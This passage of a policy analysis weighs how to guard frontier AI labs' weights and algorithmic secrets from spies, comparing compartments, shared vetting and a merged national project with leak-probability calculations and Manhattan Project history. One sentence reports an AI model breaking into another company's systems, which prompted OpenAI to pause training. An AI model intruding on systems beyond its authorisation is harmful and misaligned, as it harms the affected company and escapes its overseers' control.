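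The two sides were partly thinking of different kinds of work. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many parts of the project. Most of his workers built and ran factories, where a welder did not need to know what the pipes would carry. Designing the bomb at Los Alamos was an open problem that needed ideas from several fields, and Groves let Oppenheimer keep his regular lectures for senior staff there. Frontier AI research probably has more in common with Los Alamos than with the factories at Hanford, though building and guarding a data centre is closer to factory work.

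The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. Army technicians there were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After security officers let Feynman explain the project, the group finished nine problems in three months. Feynman thought they looked for and found better methods because they finally understood the work. But he told the story decades later as entertainment, and the technicians had also gained practice, which may explain some of the improvement.

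Dr. Chen's story leaves out a similar loss. She knows what to ask for, and someone in ALPINE can tell which part of the recipe answers her question. But much useful help in research comes from a colleague who overhears a problem and has already solved it. Compartments can cut off that help, because researchers can't request a summary of something they don't know exists.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about security measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Neither side generally denied that the strictest measures were burdensome or that they were needed to stop highly capable thieves. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the burden for a particular company. That depends on how valuable the company's insights are, how likely they are to leak, and how much compartments slow the work.

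There is little evidence on that last point for AI labs. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development, but gives no measurement. One insider said, "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." These early rules were bad for security as well as speed, since anyone who needed one part of a project had to be given access to all of it. The rules later improved, and more people got access to the parts they needed without the rest.

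Other security measures have stopped work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many other research jobs were waiting until they could meet a tougher security standard. The pauses show that a leading lab will accept delays when it thinks the danger is serious enough, but they do not show what compartments cost, because OpenAI was responding to its models' hacking abilities after one had broken into another company's systems.

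By a rough calculation, compartments would be worth having if they slowed research by less than about 18 percent. This assumes that the project is a year ahead of a rival, and that the rival closes the gap in proportion to the share of secrets it steals. Over three years, the project would lose an average of 0.83 years of its lead with 6,000 people in one pool, and 0.30 years with six compartments and 200 cross-compartment staff. Compartments would therefore save a little over half a year, or about 18 percent of the three years.

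That threshold depends heavily on the leak rate. If staff leaked as rarely as known spies appear among clearance holders, the single pool would lose less than 1 percent of its secrets, and compartments would be worthwhile only if they slowed research by less than about a quarter of 1 percent. At the Los Alamos rate, even the divided project would lose 94 percent of its secrets on average, so the threshold would be only 2 percent. A lab with that many disloyal employees would do better to find them or to let far fewer than 1,000 people know each secret.

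The calculation favors compartments more if the thief needs the whole recipe, and less if the most valuable secrets are compact ideas. It also leaves out the benefit of keeping dangerous techniques from terrorists, for which a lab might accept a greater delay. The missing number is the slowdown. Anthropic built its prototype environments partly to measure it, but did not report its findings in its October update.

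## One national project and several labs compared

A merger would remove the barriers that now keep each lab's secrets from the others. It might improve vetting or reduce the number of duplicate teams, but attackers might also try harder. The basic leak model can give a rough estimate of each of these changes.

### The same people, merged or apart

Suppose that three labs have 2,000 access holders each, that each access holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, and that the secrets have to last three years. Each lab has a 45 percent chance of a leak, and the chance that at least one of the three leaks is 83 percent. If the government moves all 6,000 people into one project and changes nothing else, the chance is still 83 percent, because the formula depends on the number of people, the leak rate and the time, not on who employs the people.

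A merger can therefore change the chance of a leak only by changing the headcount or the leak rate.

| Arrangement | Access holders | Leak rate per person per year | Chance of at least one leak in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 3 × 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| One project, nothing else changed | 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 83% |
| One project without the duplicate teams | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 59% |
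| One project that the government expands | 12,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |
| One project with better vetting | 6,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 59% |
| An expanded project with better vetting | 12,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 83% |
| Three labs with the same better vetting | 3 × 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 59% |

Halving the headcount and halving the leak rate have the same effect. If the government's vetting halves the leak rate but the government also doubles the staff to win a race, the risk stays the same. The last row matters most for the policy dispute, because it shows that better vetting helps three labs as much as it helps one project. Vetting is therefore a reason to merge only if the government could not or would not provide it to separate companies.

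### Duplicated and complementary secrets

How much a thief gains from one leak depends on how much the labs' secrets overlap. If each lab has worked out its own version of the same training recipe, a thief needs only one of them, and the chance of at least one leak is 83 percent. But the secrets might be complementary, with one lab having the best architecture, another the best training data and the third the best reinforcement learning. A thief who wants all three needs a leak from every lab, and the chance of that is about 9 percent.

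A merger affects these two kinds of secret differently, and the effects depend on whether the merged project has compartments. The table uses the same 6,000 people and the same leak rate throughout.

| Arrangement | Duplicated secrets: the thief gets the recipe | Complementary secrets: the thief gets every part |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs | 83% | 9% |
| One project, everyone sees everything | 83% | 83% |
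| One project, three sealed compartments | 45% | 9% |
| One project, three compartments, 200 people who see everything | 47% | 14% |

Merging without compartments never helps, and it does great harm if the secrets are complementary. Merging with compartments nearly halves the risk to a duplicated secret, because the project can keep one version and confine it to 2,000 people. For complementary secrets, merging with compartments at best matches separate labs, and it does slightly worse once some managers and researchers work across the compartments.

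Model weights belong in the first column because each lab's file is a complete working model, so a thief needs only one if the labs are equally advanced. If 50 people can copy the weights at each of three labs, the chance of a theft over three years is 4.4 percent. For a single project with one leading model and 50 such people, it is 1.5 percent. Both chances are low because so few people need this access, but the case for merging is still stronger for weights than for insights.

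### How alike the labs' methods are

Nobody outside the labs can compare their recipes directly, but there is some indirect evidence. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the computing power used to train it. They estimated how much of the difference between models came from computing power, progress shared across the field, the company that built the model, and features of the individual model.

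The company accounted for 14 to 18 percent of the differences in their main results. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Labs with similar computing power should therefore reach similar results, which fits the idea that their secrets are mostly duplicates.

The study measures how well each company's methods work, though, not what they are. Two labs could be equally efficient because they know the same tricks or because they know different ones. If they know different ones, someone who stole from both could train better models than either lab. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Models at the 90th percentile turned computing power into test scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so even a single lab may not use the same methods for all its models.

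Researchers at the labs give more weight to individual ideas. Current and former staff told Harris and Harris that some insights could each let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If only one of three labs has such an idea, a thief would gain much less by stealing from the other two.

Such an idea may not stay in one lab for long. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The essay suggests that a release can speed up copying, because competitors learn that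 the result is possible and put more effort into achieving it. Ideas also spread through gossip and job changes.

The essay argues that copying probably does not let a poorer lab catch up completely. A lab that learned a technique on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so what they learn from others has not removed the need for experiments. A stolen recipe might let them skip more of these, since it could include settings that public information leaves out.

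Staff are moving quickly between labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem." In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

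Suppose, as in the earlier example of lawful job changes, that 5 percent of the people who know a technique join competitors each year and that 1 in 100 of those who move discloses it. A lab where 2,000 people know the technique would lose it to a competitor about once a year, and the chance that another lab has it within three years is 95 percent. If everyone at a second lab of 2,000 then learns it, 4,000 people can leak it abroad, and the chance that at least one does so over the following three years is 70 percent, compared with 45 percent for the first lab alone. Complementary secrets therefore tend to become duplicated, and the protection from keeping them in separate labs wears off.

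Some methods will spread more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists three kinds of innovation that a company might keep to itself: proprietary data, secret algorithms, and techniques that suit only its own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. The last kind is also hard for a thief to use, since the thief would have to copy that combination as well.

The evidence suggests that labs end up with the same main ideas within months, while their data and engineering details stay different for longer. A compartmented merger could reduce the risk of those main ideas being stolen, but only if it happened before they became outdated.

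### Heavier attacks

The calculations so far leave out the attacker's response. Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson think a single project might provoke heavier and earlier attacks. This would matter for recruitment and hacking, where a foreign service decides how much effort to make, but would matter little for leaks by staff who are careless or who volunteer secrets unprompted.

The spy service that makes ten careful approaches a year has the same 26 percent chance of recruiting someone within three years whether it divides them among three labs or aims them all at one project. If a merger led the service to triple its approaches, the chance would rise to 60 percent. Better vetting would then have to cut each approach's chance of success by two-thirds to bring the overall chance back to 26 percent.

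For the rarest and most capable operations, the number of targets also matters. Suppose a state can spare three OC5 operations for American AI, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If it sends one against each of three labs, it has an 88 percent chance of stealing from at least one, but only a 13 percent chance of stealing from all three. If it sends all three against a merged project without compartments, it has an 88 percent chance of getting everything. The merger gives the attacker no advantage if the labs hold the same secrets, but a large one if their secrets are complementary. Better defences could offset some of this advantage. If they cut each operation's chance of success to 20 percent, the attacker's chance of breaching the merged project would fall to 49 percent.

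There is little evidence on whether foreign intelligence services could be trying harder to steal AI secrets than they already are. Soviet intelligence was following British atomic research almost a year before the Manhattan Project began, so consolidation did not start the spying. AI labs have also attracted attackers without any merger. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about the design of its technology. Insiders told Harris and Harris, during an investigation between 2022 and early 2024, that states were regularly stealing the labs' leading weights, though no such theft has been publicly confirmed. These accounts show that attackers are active, but not that they are trying as hard as they could.

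If Washington put all its best researchers and chips into one project, Beijing would also have more reason to believe that AI would decide the contest between them. This argument was stronger when Forethought published its paper in December 2024. Since then, the September accord, the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force have done much to give Beijing that impression. Beijing would probably find a project meant to control the technology less alarming than one meant to beat China.

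Sabotage would do more harm to a merged project than to separate labs, even if the attacker made no extra effort. Former special forces operators told Harris and Harris that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months or more. A project with only one secure site would then have to stop or move its work to a less secure building, where the weights would be easier to steal, so sabotage can be the first step of a theft. If three labs had separate sites, the same attack would disable only one. A merged project could reduce this danger by building two or three secure sites, though it would then have to watch the cables between them. Harris and Harris say the particular weakness they describe would cost a few hundred thousand dollars to fix.

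### Earlier attacks and equal capability

One reply to Forethought calls for comparing one project and several labs at equal capability rather than on the same date. The leak model can show roughly how much difference this makes. Merging three equal labs would triple the computing power available for one training run. If a leading lab's computing power grows fivefold a year, a round number for illustration, tripling it is worth about eight months of progress. Suppose separate labs would take 36 months to reach some level of capability and the merged project 28. Before reaching that level, the project's 6,000 people would accumulate 14,000 person-years and the labs' staff 18,000. At an unchanged leak rate, the chance of a leak along the way would be 75 percent for the project and 83 percent for the labs.

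Comparing by date is unfair to the merged project, as the objection says, but correcting for this makes only a small difference. A project that reached the same point eight months sooner would also have eight months less to build its defences. It is uncertain whether the merged project would be faster, because bureaucracy might slow it down, and its leaders could stop to investigate a worrying result without fear that a domestic rival would overtake them.

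Earlier attacks also matter more for insights than for weights, because a stolen insight can still improve models the thief trains years later. If a merger prompted China to attack sooner, the project would therefore need to protect its compact insights before its weights.

### What could go wrong during the merger

The calculations leave out the merger period, when the project would be at its weakest. If confusion in the first year doubled the leak rate to 1 in 5,000, and better vetting and monitoring then cut it to half the original rate, the expected number of leaks after three years would be 1.8, the same as without a merger. The merger would lower the expected total only from the fourth year. That might be too late on the shorter timetables that many advocates of a national project expect.

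Spies already in the labs would join the project too. If Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every American frontier lab, the merged project would start with several Chinese sources on its staff. Each could reach the other labs' secrets unless compartments were in place on the first day. New checks might catch some, but Britain checked Fuchs repeatedly and kept clearing him.

Because the ordinary clearance process is slow, Harris and Harris suggest having private background-check companies do the new checks, with an executive order making access depend on the results. They also want the order to protect labs from lawsuits by people dismissed for failing the checks. Quicker checks would make the project more like the Manhattan Project, where Groves put speed first.

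Many of the people who would need vetting were born abroad. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) studied 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those who worked at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe. Metz and Tan report that the first 11 researchers Meta named to its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them born in China. About 70 percent of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley come from abroad, according to Lawfare.

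These figures do not show what share of researchers could not get a clearance, because a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, conference authors are not the same group as lab staff, and many immigrants have become citizens. Non-citizens generally cannot hold a clearance, but they can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which the national laboratories use to employ foreign scientists. Harris and Harris want the government to expand that programme aggressively. Even so, a project that admitted only people the government could clear quickly would probably lose a substantial part of its research staff.

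The export order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 did something similar. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that about two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners. The department ended the order on 30 June. The episode shows how abruptly the government can cut off a lab's foreign researchers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much work was lost, and the researchers kept the knowledge they already had.

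People who lost their access in a merger would keep their knowledge too. Suppose that 1,000 of the 6,000 refuse to join or fail the checks, that one in ten of them goes to a foreign competitor, and that one in 20 of those 100 discloses an important secret. That makes five disclosures, nearly three times the model's estimate for the whole project over three years. The inputs are guesses, but a merger that shed people carelessly could cause more leaks than it prevented. The project could reduce the leaks by paying such people to work on older models or open research.

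In ordinary conditions, few Chinese researchers leave American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at such institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did six years later. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. But even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

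With several labs, unhappy staff can also move to another one. A Chinese researcher, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious threat. With a single national project, he might have had no comparable employer in the United States. However, Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best researchers regard the work as a calling and would put up with a remote site and close surveillance to take part. Axios reports that top researchers want computing power, influence over what their employer builds and the freedom to pursue their own approach. A national project could offer more computing power than any lab, but probably less influence and freedom.

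### Arrangements in between

The government could give several labs the protection that a national project would have. The companies would keep their own staff and models, while federal agencies would vet employees, brief the labs on foreign spying and test their defences. Harris and Harris want the NSA to work directly with every frontier lab on software and cyber security, whether or not a national project goes ahead. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the security industry that aims to give American labs the option of the highest RAND security level within three years, by mid-2028.

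If such help halved the leak rate at all three labs, the chance of at least one leak over three years would fall from 83 to 59 percent, as it would in a merged project with the same vetting. The chance that all three leaked would fall from 9 to 2 percent. But these reductions depend on every lab taking part. If one lab kept its old leak rate, the chance of at least one leak would be 70 percent, and a thief seeking a recipe held by several labs would know to target that one. Common security therefore needs a rule that binds all the labs, with inspectors who can enforce it.

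The existing plans also concentrate on weights and data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes protecting algorithmic secrets as probably more neglected than protecting weights. A common standard that left out algorithmic secrets would cover only the easier part of the problem.

A second possibility is for the labs to share a training site but keep their own researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would do its frontier training at one cluster. The paper judges this less secure than a national project and more secure than a corporate one. The leak model supports the idea for weights, because 50 people guarding one shared cluster are a smaller risk than 50 at each of three labs. Sharing a cluster would not help protect insights, which the companies' researchers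 would still know. Each allied government would also probably want to vouch for its own people, which is how Fuchs got into Los Alamos.

The government could also create a joint project in which each former lab became a compartment. This would keep the labs' existing barriers, give everyone the same guards and vetting, and allow the project to retire duplicate recipes one at a time. To find the duplicates, reviewers would have to read all three labs' recipes. Ten reviewers would add little risk, about 0.3 percent over three years, but the labs' owners might resist showing them anything. Harris and Harris suggest giving investors a share of the profits from models that the project could safely sell, perhaps in proportion to what each company was worth when they merged.

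Forethought sketches a narrower joint project that would do only the main training and safety testing. Several companies would then get access to models nearly as good as its best ones, adapt them and sell the results. If the companies used the models through an interface, they would never need the weights, and far fewer people would have to know how to train a frontier model. Some other safeguards against concentrated power would weaken security. For example, Hadshar and Davidson mention requiring a dominant developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Each buyer would add people with access to weights.

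Any of these arrangements could come before a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised project without enough security could damage national security more than the present situation does. If the government first vetted staff at the separate labs and helped to build secure sites, a later project could begin with both in place. The first-year rise in leaks would be smaller, and the labs would still be safer if the merger never happened. The Super Intelligence Force may soon have to take a position on this. According to Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, it has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role in advanced AI should be, which puts its report in early 2027.
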